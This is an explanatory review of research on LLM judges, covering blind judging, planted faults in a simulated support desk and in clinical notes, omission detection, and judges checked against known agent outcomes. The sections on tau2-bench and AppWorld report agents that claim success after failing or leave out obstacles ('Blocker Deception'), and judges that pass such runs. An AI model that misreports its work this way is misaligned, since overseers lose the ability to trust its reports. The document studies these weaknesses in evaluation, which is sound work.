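A judge without evidence doesn't have to guess if it can answer that there is not enough information. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave judges 300 real-world claims and four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information. In one condition, each claim came with the evidence that annotators had collected for it, mixed with items written for other claims. In the other, the judges received only the unrelated items.

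Two judges, Qwen models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), were tested both with and without the evidence. The 9B judge gave a verdict other than "not enough information" on 203 claims with the evidence and 43 without it. For the 27B judge, the counts were 146 and 21. So without the evidence, both judges mostly answered "not enough information", as they should have.

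Of the remaining verdicts, 27 of the 43 and 17 of the 21 matched the annotators' label, so not all were mistakes. The models may have known some of the answers from training, and some of the unrelated items may have been relevant to the claim after all.

The 27B judge's caution made it less accurate when the evidence was present. It answered "not enough information" on 151 of the 300 claims, though that was the right verdict for only 45 of the 300. It got 156 claims right, compared with 186 for the 9B judge. One claim said that a court had jailed two named men for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, but the 27B judge did not. The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the larger model was arguably following it more literally. Pavlíček and colleagues had developed that prompt with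 the 9B model, so the difference may be due more to the prompt than to model size.

In another procedure, several model roles quote passages and an auditor checks what each quotation establishes. With the evidence withheld, the 9B version refuted the claim that a year of being vegan saves 365 animals. It relied on a passage about a prank website called React 365, which shared only the number with the claim. The quotation was genuine, so checking that it existed in the source could not catch the mistake. Both single judges answered that they had too little information.

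### Hiding an agent's tool outputs

In one study of software agents, withholding evidence made no measurable difference to the main judge. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, had agents write tests for known bugs. A good test should fail on the faulty code, pass once the bug is fixed, and still fail after an unrelated change. Neither the agent nor the judge saw the runs that showed whether a test met these conditions. Only 208 of 1,255 trajectories produced a test that did.

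The judges scored the quality of each trajectory. Their performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful trajectory gets a higher score than an unsuccessful one, with 0.5 for guessing. The main judge, Qwen3-32B, reached 0.728 with the full trajectory and 0.718 when a placeholder replaced every tool output. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 0.070 to a gain of 0.050, so a moderate loss is still possible. On the 1,151 trajectories that both judges had scored in both conditions, a 14B judge's AUC fell by 0.047 without the tool outputs, with an interval that excluded zero.

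With the tool outputs hidden, the judge could still read the bug report, the agent's account of its work and the test the agent had submitted. Much of what makes a test good is visible in its code, whereas an agent's reply doesn't show whether a refund succeeded. Yan and colleagues warn that a judge whose scores hold up without the tool outputs may be relying on the agent's account.

Telling the 32B judge how the submitted test had behaved on the faulty code raised its AUC to 0.831 and helped far more than showing it the full record of tool outputs. All 208 good tests had run and failed on that code, so this fact alone ruled out the 533 trajectories whose tests had not. Showing the judge the actual bug fix made no measurable difference.

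### What pushes a blind judge towards passing or flagging

A judge can rely on its own answer even when told to grade against a reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with false ones and asked judges to grade strictly against the reference supplied. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Across the judges, the most serious error was rejecting answers that matched the reference. Accuracy barely fell when the replacement matched the answer the judge would have given. GPT-5 lost only about two points on the same questions, so the weakness is not necessarily as severe in newer judges.

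With no reference at all, a judge's mistaken belief can cause a false alarm or a false pass. Suppose the kettle shop gives customers 14 days to return an item, but a judge that hasn't seen the policy assumes they have 30. The judge may flag the reply if the agent correctly tells the customer 14 days, or pass it if the agent makes the same mistake as the judge and says 30.

On other matters the judge has no answer of its own, so it relies more on how plausible the work sounds. The house-extension reply passed because it was sensible and consistent. Kumar and colleagues also added a check for contradictions within the answer, made without the source. False alarms on RAGTruth fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but detection fell from 65% to 30%. The marked errors contradicted the source passages but not the rest of the answer, so a judge that treats coherence as a sign of correctness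 will pass them.

That doesn't explain why blind Gemini flagged 80% of the correct sentences in news summaries, which were presumably plausible too. The procedure probably contributed. The prompt listed kinds of defects to look for, and the researchers ran the judge three times and counted any complaint that appeared in at least one run. This raises false alarms for both blind and informed judges, but more for blind ones. With a single run and a neutral question, the same model might well have looked more lenient.

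Judges give more false passes when missing evidence looks like evidence that nothing is wrong. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four judges to review answers that cited technical standards for the internet. Newer standards had replaced some of the cited ones, which the judges could infer from the opening summaries of the old and new standards. Some judges also received a line from an official-looking record that listed the old standard as in force, because the researchers had removed the replacement from it.

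| Judge | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone (of 24) | Caught with the incomplete record added (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges passed most of the citations they missed without comment. They also caught fewer when the record contained only the true statement that no replacement was recorded. They had apparently treated the absence of a recorded replacement as confirmation. A payment log that lists no failed refunds because the logging software crashed could mislead a judge in the same way.

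The permitted verdicts also matter. In the LLM-AggreFact test, a judge could only call a claim supported or unsupported. Without the document, "unsupported" was the closest verdict to "I can't tell". Of the claims that the document supported, Gemini called 43% unsupported without the document and 15% with it. The fact-checking judges had a third verdict, for insufficient information, and usually gave it. But the two studies used different models and claims, and neither ran the same judge with and without the third verdict, so they don't show how much that option contributed.

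### From benchmarks to deployed judges

Half of the claims in the LLM-AggreFact test were unsupported. Where such claims are rarer, a larger share of the same judge's flags would be wrong. Gemini's results imply that it detected about 58% of unsupported claims without the source document and 74% with it. If only 50 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, Gemini would catch 29 of them without the document and raise about 409 false alarms. With the document, it would catch 37 and raise about 143 false alarms, so roughly four out of five of its flags would still be wrong.

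The benchmarks also supply a correct source that usually contains the answer. A company adding evidence to its own judge may have only an incomplete log or an outdated policy, and the results of Shah and colleagues suggest that such a record can do harm. Withholding experiments also cannot show how often a deployed judge lacks the decisive fact, because the researcher chooses what to remove.

In most of these experiments, the work under review was also fixed in advance. Only the revision experiments changed the work in response to the judge's verdict, for at most three rounds and without any training. An agent trained for months on rewards from a judge without the source has much more opportunity to learn what that judge can't check, so its failures could be harder to detect than those in any of these benchmarks.

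## Experiments that plant a known fault or omission

An experimenter can also damage the work itself instead of withholding material from the judge. Suppose the shop's agent handled a refund correctly. The experimenter deletes the eligibility check from the record and leaves the rest unchanged. Because the experimenter knows what is wrong with the new version and at which step, its label is exact and no annotator has to decide. The original version serves as a matched control, with the same customer, order and wording, so the experimenter can calculate paired discrimination.

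This method works only if the original was sound and the edit introduced a fault. In a simulated shop, a program can guarantee both. In realistic documents, neither is easy to guarantee, as Fox and colleagues found when they tried to delete single facts from clinical notes.

### A simulated support desk

Mohammadi wrote a script that handles each refund request in six steps. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, pays the refund or escalates the case, and replies. A second program changes one step of a correct run and replays the rest so that the tools' responses stay consistent with the change. The test has 400 trajectories, made up of 50 examples of each of six faults and 100 clean runs.

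Two of the judges used Qwen 2.5 14B, a small model by current standards. One received only the request and the reply, while the other received every step, with instructions to check each one against the shop's written procedure. The table gives the share of runs that each judge flagged, with paired discrimination in brackets.

| Planted fault | Does the reply change? | Judge that sees only the reply | Judge that checks each step |
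|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Pays without checking eligibility | No | 74% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Pays the wrong amount | No | 76% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Stops before resolving the case | Yes | 100% (0.66) | 96% (0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% (0.16) | 18% (0.18) |
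| None (clean runs) | – | 33% | 0% |

In the first four rows, the reply-only judge received the same text as in the clean version, so its detection rates of 34% to 76% don't measure detection of the planted faults. The judge flagged many replies even without visible evidence of a fault, although its prompt said that not seeing the steps is no evidence of one. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds and none of the 50 clean escalations that involved an expired return window, a non-refundable item or the wrong customer. Paying the wrong amount and paying without a check can happen only when the agent pays a refund, so those two faults fell among replies that the judge tended to flag anyway.

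The reply-only judge distinguished faulty versions from clean ones only for the two faults that change the reply. Its paired discrimination was 0.39 for faults that led to a wrong outcome and 0.05 for those that didn't. Its flag rates for the same groups, 84% and 45%, also give the false impression that it is better at noticing serious mistakes.

The step-checking judge caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. But 100 clean runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. If the rate were that high and 5% of real cases were faulty, only about 55% of the judge's flags would be right.

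The same judge rarely checked the reply against the steps, although it had both and its prompt said that the agent may assert only what the tools' responses support. Mohammadi used four invented promises. The judge caught one, an apology voucher, all 8 times, but it caught the other three, such as a courier coming to collect the item, only once in 42 times. In at least 39 of the 41 misses, the judge's written reasoning discussed the reply, and in at least 11 it mentioned the invented promise and accepted it.

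A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with the same step-checking prompt. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one, so its verdicts couldn't separate faulty runs from clean ones. It still had a detection rate of 99% and an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for the reply-only Qwen judge, because three quarters of the runs were faulty and flagging everything gives a high F1 in such a set. The model did pick up something about where the faults were, since it named the right step in 222 of its 297 detections. With only one model and one prompt, the test can't show whether the model or the prompt caused the poor verdicts.

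### Separating what the judge sees from what it has to do

The two Qwen judges differed in both their instructions and their input, so either difference could explain the gap in their results. Mohammadi therefore published predictions and then ran all four combinations of instructions and input in one session. There were now 141 clean runs, so every fault had its own control.

| Judge sees | Judge's task | False alarms | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, reply changed |
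|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Assess the reply | 23% | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| All steps | Assess the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

Telling the judge to check the agent's steps made no difference when it couldn't see them. Showing it the steps helped a great deal, even when it was asked only to assess the reply. In that setup, the judge flagged all 100 refunds that the agent had paid without checking or in the wrong amount. It often missed lapses that didn't directly affect the payment, flagging 32 of 50 requests for an invented product code and 6 of 50 pointless order lookups. When it was also told to go through the steps one by one, it flagged the lapses it had missed.

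Neither instruction solved the problem of invented promises. Paired discrimination on them was 0.26 when the judge assessed the reply and 0.18 when it checked the steps, a difference within the margin of error. Developers who want to check both the procedure and the reply may need a separate check of the reply, which Mohammadi didn't test.

### Deleting a fact from a clinical note

The step-checking judge found every skipped eligibility check, which is a type of omission. It probably helped that the prompt contained a numbered list of the required steps and that each run had only about six. A judge of clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe has only the transcript of the consultation and no such list.

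To test such judges, Fox and colleagues needed notes that lacked one known fact and were otherwise complete. Deleting a fact from clinicians' own notes would not have produced these, because the notes already had several gaps. An audit of 98 such notes from two public collections found material discrepancies with the transcript in every one, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

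The researchers therefore worked from the transcripts. A model listed the facts in each consultation without seeing any note, and three further model calls checked the list for errors. To test this method, the researchers ran it on consultations whose human writers had listed the facts themselves, and it recovered 646 of 650 facts. They then used each list to repair the clinician's note, and the repaired note became the clean version. The faulty version lacked one fact or, for comparison, contained an added or altered statement.

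Deleting a fact was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the clinical notes. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, a panel of models from different companies accepted only 71. In most of the rejected attempts, the fact remained somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, 298 with an omission and 202 with an addition or alteration. The main tests used 495 of these pairs, along with 112 clean notes.

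Fox and colleagues built eight versions of a judge on one GPT model. The versions differed in whether they checked accuracy alone or completeness too, whether they answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and whether they ran once or eight times. The researchers measured the share of pairs in which the judge rated the faulty note below its clean version, counting ties as half. On this pair score, guessing gives 0.5. (They also use the name paired discrimination, but the scale differs from Mohammadi's. For a yes-or-no judge, a pair score of 0.5 corresponds to 0 on his scale, and 0.75 corresponds to 0.5.)

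The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. A deployed judge has a harder task because it has no clean note to compare with. The two yes-or-no versions that checked completeness flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of clean notes. The best of the versions that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes, a difference that could be chance.

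The two halves of the benchmark were built in different rounds, which might explain some of the gap. But the best version also scored 0.83 on a separate set of clinical texts in which physicians had labelled the wrong statements, so the high scores on added and altered content are not limited to this benchmark. No comparable outside check exists for the omissions. A Gemini model showed the same gap, scoring 0.95 to 0.96 on added or altered content and 0.55 to 0.68 on omissions. One Gemini version caught about 20% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 1% to 4%, so the weakness is less severe in some models, although Gemini, unlike the GPT judge, was allowed some reasoning.

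People may not show the same gap between catching omissions and catching factual errors. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions and about the same share of factual errors. The task was different, so the comparison is rough.

### Why gaps are hard to notice

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, found the weakness in a task that needs no medical knowledge. They gave 14 models an original document (a poem, a sequence of numbers or a change to computer code) and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, and asked for the missing lines. A short program could solve the task by comparing the texts line by line. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71%, and no model exceeded 40% on code. When three of the models had to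 find inserted lines instead, they scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code.

Fu and colleagues attribute the weakness to attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate each piece of its input to the others, because a deleted line leaves nothing to relate to. They tested this by inserting the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. The average score rose from 67% to 83% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 40% to 62% for Llama 4 Maverick. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the markers also show where the gaps are and how many there are, which would help any reader. Nor can the markers fix the problem for judges, because anyone able to place them would already know about the omissions.

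The models did worse when fewer lines were missing. This is a concern for judging, where a piece of work may lack only one important item. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may well do better at literal comparison. But Fu and colleagues caution that even a perfect score would not show that a model can notice a missing argument or piece of evidence, where there is no original to compare against.

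### Five remedies that didn't work

Fox and colleagues first tried the usual ways of improving a judge. Asking it to check completeness as well as accuracy mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing. When the judge gave a single yes-or-no answer, detection of omissions rose from 9.6% to 40.3% and false alarms from 8.9% to 31.8%. Switching from a yes-or-no verdict to a score brought both rates down to around 5%. Combining eight runs helped slightly. Together, these changes raised the pair score from 0.50 to 0.63, so they did more than shift the judge's threshold for flagging a note, but no combination produced a judge that could pick out incomplete notes with few false alarms.

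Rewording the prompt did little more. The researchers' company had a judge in production whose prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line didn't help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. This was a real improvement, but the judge still flagged about one clean note in eight, above the 10% limit the researchers had set for deployment.

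Finally, they used an optimiser, a program that repeatedly has a model rewrite the prompt and keeps the versions that score better. One rewrite gained 5.2 points on the consultations used to select it but lost 2.3 points on new ones. Another gained 0.4 points on new consultations, far less than the variation between runs.

Fox and colleagues required the judges in all these tests to answer briefly and without a separate reasoning stage, to match the budgets of deployed systems. This restriction probably hid some of what the judges could do, because one of the optimiser's prompts told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, which a judge can't do in a short answer.

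### Checking one fact at a time

Fox and colleagues designed a procedure for catching omissions in clinical notes, such as a missing allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin that the patient mentioned. One model call lists the facts established in the transcript, about 39 per consultation. This call isn't given the note, so a gap in the note can't cause a gap in the list. Another call removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest by clinical importance. The judge then checks whether the note records each listed fact, so it doesn't have to identify the allergy itself. A simple rule flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

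This procedure flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of clean notes. It caught 39.7% of omissions of critical facts. The final rule catches more omissions than a threshold on the average of the answers, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. In a smaller test on consultations set aside for the purpose, clean notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the threshold caught 7.6% of omissions and the rule caught 20.6%.

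With the optimiser's prompt, the judge does the same task in a single call. With reasoning turned on, it lists the facts, checks them and gives a score out of 10, and any score below 10 counts as a flag. A majority vote over three runs caught 36.9% of omissions with 6.2% false alarms. This method costs about a tenth as much per note as the longer procedure, but it returns only a number, while the longer procedure shows a clinician which fact is missing.

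Listing the facts is only part of what helps. On the consultations set aside for testing, the pair scores for omissions were as follows.

| Judge | Pair score |
|---|---|
| Gives one overall score | 0.57 |
| The same, with the list of facts in its prompt | 0.63 |
| The same, with reasoning but no list | 0.67 |
| The same, with both | 0.70 |
| Gives a separate verdict on each listed fact | 0.79 |

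A judge that had the list and room to reason still did worse than one that had to give a verdict on every fact. When it gave a single score, the judge used only four different values for all 198 notes, even with the list.

The winning procedure may suit the benchmark better than it suits the task, because both rely on listing facts from transcripts. Fox and colleagues reply that a cruder fact-by-fact procedure, with different prompts and a different model making the list, reached 0.80 on the same pairs. They also gave a physician ten notes on which their procedure and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without revealing which judge had said what. The physician sided with the procedure every time, but the physician is a co-author, and ten selected disagreements are a small sample. Composo, which sells evaluation tools, produced the study and designed the procedure. The researchers have released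 the benchmark, the prompts and the judges' verdicts, so others can repeat the comparison.

The longer procedure is also worse at catching invented content. Its pair score on added or altered statements, calculated from the average coverage, was 0.66, below all eight ordinary versions, while the single call scored 0.98. The longer procedure scored low because an invented symptom doesn't make any real fact absent. A developer would have to run an accuracy judge beside it.

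### When the missing piece is available elsewhere

Both methods fail when the main statement of a fact is missing from a note but the fact still appears elsewhere in it. For example, the examination section may no longer record a finding that the doctor's assessment still cites. Of the 293 omissions in the benchmark's main tests, 57 are of this kind. The longer procedure flagged none of them, and the single call flagged four, or 7%, which is about its false-alarm rate on clean notes.

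It is debatable whether these 57 cases are failures, because the fact still appears elsewhere in the note, where the judge finds it and a clinician who reads the whole note usually will too. Fox and colleagues answer that the surviving mention is nearly always under a different heading, so a reader who consults only the examination section will miss it. Without these cases, detection would be about 31% for the longer procedure and 44% for the single call, so both methods would still miss more than half of omissions.

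A similar problem occurs with logical proofs. In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles made of facts and rules and asked for every valid proof of a conclusion. Under Rule 5 of one puzzle, the conditions Operational and Dispensers together imply a third, Controlled. The model QwQ-32B drew the conclusion from the two conditions without citing the rule. The language-model judges accepted this step, but Prover9, a program that checks formal logic, rejected it because the conclusion doesn't follow from the two conditions alone.

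Wu and colleagues suggest that the judges supplied the missing rule themselves. They could have taken it from the puzzle, and the proof's conclusion was true. But the task was to grade the proof as written, and a judge that fills in missing steps while reading will not notice that they are missing.

Judges can also be too strict. In the same puzzle, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rejected a valid step that combined several inferences. Overall, it agreed with human annotators on 77% of steps when it judged them directly, even with a reference. Agreement was 98.8% when it only translated the steps into formal notation and Prover9 judged them. The annotators were co-authors of the paper, and these figures don't show how many of the judges' errors involved a missing premise.

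### Planted faults and real ones

A model left the rule out of that proof without being told to, so at least some planted omissions have natural counterparts. This example doesn't show how well results on planted faults carry over to natural ones.

Mohammadi let Qwen 2.5 14B run the support desk for 60 cases. A rule-based program found faults in 13, and in every one the agent had stopped too early. There may have been more faults, because the program can't detect pointless lookups or invented promises. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same set-up. The planted early stops ended with a message that the agent would get back to the customer, whereas in the seven cases the judge missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a resolution.

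The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 failures, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 cases in which the program found no fault, while the step-checking judge flagged 4 of those. Thirteen failures are too few to rank the judges, and the model was grading its own work. Still, the step-checking judge's large advantage on planted faults doesn't appear here. That advantage depended partly on the choice of faults, since two thirds of the planted ones left the reply unchanged. In 75 of them, the reply stated the correct amount although the agent had paid a different one. The real agent stated the amount it had actually paid in all 20 of its refund replies, so a wrong payment would have changed the reply that the reply-only judge saw.

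Fox and colleagues tested their methods on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. A verification panel had confirmed an omission in 87 and found nothing wrong in the other 174. With the thresholds from the benchmark, the longer procedure flagged 51.7% of the notes with an omission and 22.4% of the others. The single call flagged 85.1% of the notes with an omission and 44.2% of the others. Both rates were higher than in the benchmark because the real notes were generally less complete. The longer procedure found 2.0 missing facts per real note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark. Some of the apparent false alarms may be omissions that the panel missed.

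After the researchers reset its threshold on the real notes, the single call caught 32.2% of omissions with a 5.2% false-alarm rate. The best ordinary judge, still at its old threshold, caught 29.9% with a 9.8% false-alarm rate. On the planted omissions, the single call had caught 36.9% and the judge 8.3%. Much of the gap between the two methods therefore disappeared on real notes, where the single call's remaining advantage was mainly its lower false-alarm rate.

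## Failed work that passes: judges checked against known outcomes

The step-checking judge's large advantage on planted faults disappeared when a real agent ran Mohammadi's support desk, but that test had only 13 known failures. Agent benchmarks provide far more known failures. Each task runs in a simulated shop, website or computer, and a program compares the final state of the database or files with the state the task required. Because the outcome is known before a judge reads the run, researchers don't need to plant faults to count the failures that the judge passes.

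### Agents that report success after failing

Advani collected 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The agents used eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The benchmark's program marked 8,146 runs as successful and 1,730 as failed.

To find the false successes, Advani searched the closing message of every failed run for two sets of phrases: claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "all set", and admissions or hand-offs, such as "I cannot" or "shall I proceed". A run counts as a false success if its message matches only the first set, and as an honest failure if it matches only the second. All other runs count as ambiguous.

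| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

There were 616 false successes, 36% of the failures and about 6% of all runs. The phrase lists are crude. For example, an agent's truthful report that it cancelled an order it should have left alone would match the first set. A human who read 100 of the runs labelled as false successes confirmed 92, so such cases are probably too rare to change the overall finding.

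The figure for telecom may be low because the simulated customer can also act in those tasks and can see whether the fix worked. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. Advani presents this explanation as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain of its kind in the benchmark and differs from the others in other ways too.

The share of failures that were false successes also varied by model, at 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is trained to reason at length before it answers, and in these runs its reasoning tended to explain why the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

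In the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. They record "success" or "fail" in a database at the end, so Advani didn't need the phrase lists. Two of the four agent designs always recorded success when they finished, so Advani used only the other two. Those two had 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, and they recorded "success" in 1,425 of them (76%). They recorded success 2,014 times in total, so about 71% of their success reports were false.

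The 76% leaves out 1,042 runs in which these agents stopped without recording anything. If all of those runs failed, about half of all failures were false successes. The agents also ran on models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents.

### How well judges spotted the false successes

Advani then gave five judges about 95 false successes and 105 real successes from tau2-bench and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Each judge answered yes or no and stated its confidence, which Advani converted into a score for how likely the run was to have failed. Advani measured performance by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for the bug-test trajectories. Here it is the chance that a false success gets a higher failure score than a real success, and guessing would give 0.5.

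| Judge | Released | Whole run | Closing message removed | Whole run and task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 0.573 | 0.551 | – |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 0.478 | 0.554 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |

No judge scored above 0.640 with any prompt. The prompts not shown in the table gave the judge a checklist, told it to go through the run turn by turn, or left out everything the agent had written, keeping only the customer's messages and the tool results. With about 100 runs of each kind, each figure has a margin of error of roughly ±0.08, so most of the figures in the table are indistinguishable from guessing.

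The last column is the most surprising, because the specification lists the actions the agent was expected to take, and a judge could compare that list with the tool calls. The agent never saw the specification. When the closing message was present in both prompts, adding the specification raised Sonnet's score from 0.576 to 0.632 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.529. It may have helped a little, but not nearly enough to make either judge reliable. Advani concludes that the judges had the information and failed to use it, noting that Sonnet's score went from 0.640 to 0.632, but the 0.640 came from a prompt without the closing message and the 0.632 from one with it.

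These results may not generalize to every judge, for two reasons. First, the five judges were between about nine months and two years old when Advani published the study in June 2026, and all are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Several of the agents ran on stronger models than the judges. Second, Advani cut each tool result to 300 characters when preparing the runs for a separate set of classifiers. If the judges read the same shortened text, they were missing some of the evidence.

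### Simple classifiers and an uneven comparison

Those classifiers are small statistical programs that learn from labelled examples. On tau2-bench they counted words and word pairs in the closing message, and on AppWorld they counted the agent's calls and pairs of consecutive calls. On tasks that weren't in the training data, one of them reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. The judges' best scores were 0.64 and 0.54.

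The tau2-bench gap is real, but it probably makes the classifier look better than it is. A false success had to contain a claim of completion and no admission of failure, while a real success could end in any way. A classifier that counts words can exploit that difference, which has nothing to do with whether the task succeeded. When Advani trained a classifier without the closing messages, its AUROC fell only from 0.934 to 0.924, so there were useful signs elsewhere in the runs. But those signs transferred poorly between businesses. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, had an AUROC of at most about 0.70.

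On AppWorld, comparing the judges with the classifier is misleading because they were doing different jobs. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, while the classifier had learned to separate false successes from honest failures. The test set consisted of 100 of each and no successful runs, so the right answer for the judges was always no. A perfect judge would give all 200 runs the same verdict and, if it was equally sure of each, would score exactly 0.5. The judges also had little evidence, because they saw only the names of the calls and not the data that came back.

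Advani also reports what share of false successes each method would catch if a company reviewed only 10% of its runs. The classifier caught 72% and the best judge 13%, but they were tested on very different sets of runs. The published figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, against about 45% in the judge's. Flagging 10% of a set like the judge's can catch only about 22% of the false successes, even if every flag is right. Most of the fivefold difference therefore comes from the sets. The judge still did badly, because 58% of its flags were right, not much better than the 45% expected from picking runs at random. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and Advani recommends it only for choosing which runs a person should look at.

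### Why a failed run can look finished

Advani argues that judges take a confident closing message as evidence that the agent did the work. When the judges compared false successes with honest failures, they rated the honest failure as the worse run in 70% to 82% of pairs. Both runs had failed, so a judge that went by the outcome would have shown no preference.

The preference held for every prompt, though, including those that hid the closing message or all of the agent's text, so wording can't explain it in those cases. A judge may give credit for visible activity. An agent that admits failure has often stopped before changing anything, while one that claims success may have made several changes, some of them wrong.

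In a small experiment to isolate the effect of wording, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite only the last message of 50 honest failures, so that "I'm unable to process this refund" became a report that the refund had gone through. The tool calls stayed the same. Of the 45 runs that had originally contained an explicit admission of failure, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11. Confident language was therefore enough to change about a quarter of the verdicts, and in the rest the judge apparently relied on something else. The word-counting classifier also did poorly, recognizing only 10 of the 50 rewritten runs as false successes.

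AppWorld runs have no closing message, and Advani suggests that judges take a long series of calls as a sign of completion. The evidence for this is thin. False successes averaged more calls than honest failures on the hardest tasks (51 against 34) but fewer on the easiest (23 against 37).

An agent can also make its work look finished by leaving out of its report an obstacle that blocked it, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists "Blocker Deception" among its topics. Every sentence in such a report may be true, and a judge given only the report has no evidence of the problem. A judge given the full record could find the error message if it checked for one.

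### Agreement bias on websites, computers and robots

Judges show the same leniency when they can see what happened on the screen. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested judges that accept both images and text, from more than 13 model families by their count. The agents being judged shopped and posted on simulated websites, used desktop programs, or controlled a robot arm that had to hang up a tool. For the web and desktop tasks, the judges received about 1,300 runs, each as a series of screenshots and actions. Scripts with access to the underlying data determined the true outcomes for these tasks, after the researchers corrected errors in some of the web scripts.

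They call the tendency to approve flawed runs agreement bias. Their summary gives a failure detection rate "as low as 50%", but several models did worse, and the weakest flagged only 34% of failed runs. All 14 models in the main comparison passed more runs than had succeeded. Jain and colleagues had already found the same tendency in 14 judges of other kinds of work.

In one web task, an agent had to find the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched for the product, opened the first result and added it to the cart without sorting by price or checking any alternative. The judge approved the run and gave reasons for calling it correct. In another run, the judge approved an answer that nothing on the agent's screens supported.

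Andrade and colleagues tried the usual remedies with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the web tasks. The model detected 44% of failures when asked for a verdict without written reasoning, 47% with step-by-step reasoning, 48% with a majority vote over several answers, 53% with a rubric written for the benchmark, and 55% with its built-in reasoning mode. Detection fell to 36% when it had to choose between success and failure with no middle grade. Across 28 versions of the scoring instructions, the judges still leaned towards approval. Voting helps little because the errors aren't random. A single answer was right only 48% of the time on failed web runs, so the majority was often wrong too.

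### Stating what success looks like first

Andrade and colleagues propose a two-step remedy they call self-grounded verification. First, the model receives the task and the opening screenshot, but not the agent's actions, and describes what a successful run should include. For the shopping task, that might be sorting the products by price. Then the same model receives the full run and its own description, and gives a verdict.

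The table shows five of the 14 models, with Youden's index (detection rate minus false-alarm rate) for each.

| Judge | Failures detected, one step → two steps | Successes accepted, one step → two steps | Youden's index, one step → two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% → 51% | 96% → 90% | 0.30 → 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% → 65% | 96% → 92% | 0.36 → 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% → 76% | 94% → 88% | 0.49 → 0.64 |
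| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 78% | 90% → 87% | 0.54 → 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 78% → 87% | 86% → 85% | 0.64 → 0.72 |

Detection improved most for GPT-4.1 Mini, by 25 points. Most models also rejected a few more successful runs, but the index rose for all 14, so the method did more than make them stricter. Some of the extra rejections are defensible. For example, the scripts accept a run that bought the first product in the list if that product happened to be the cheapest, but a judge that requires a price comparison rejects the run.

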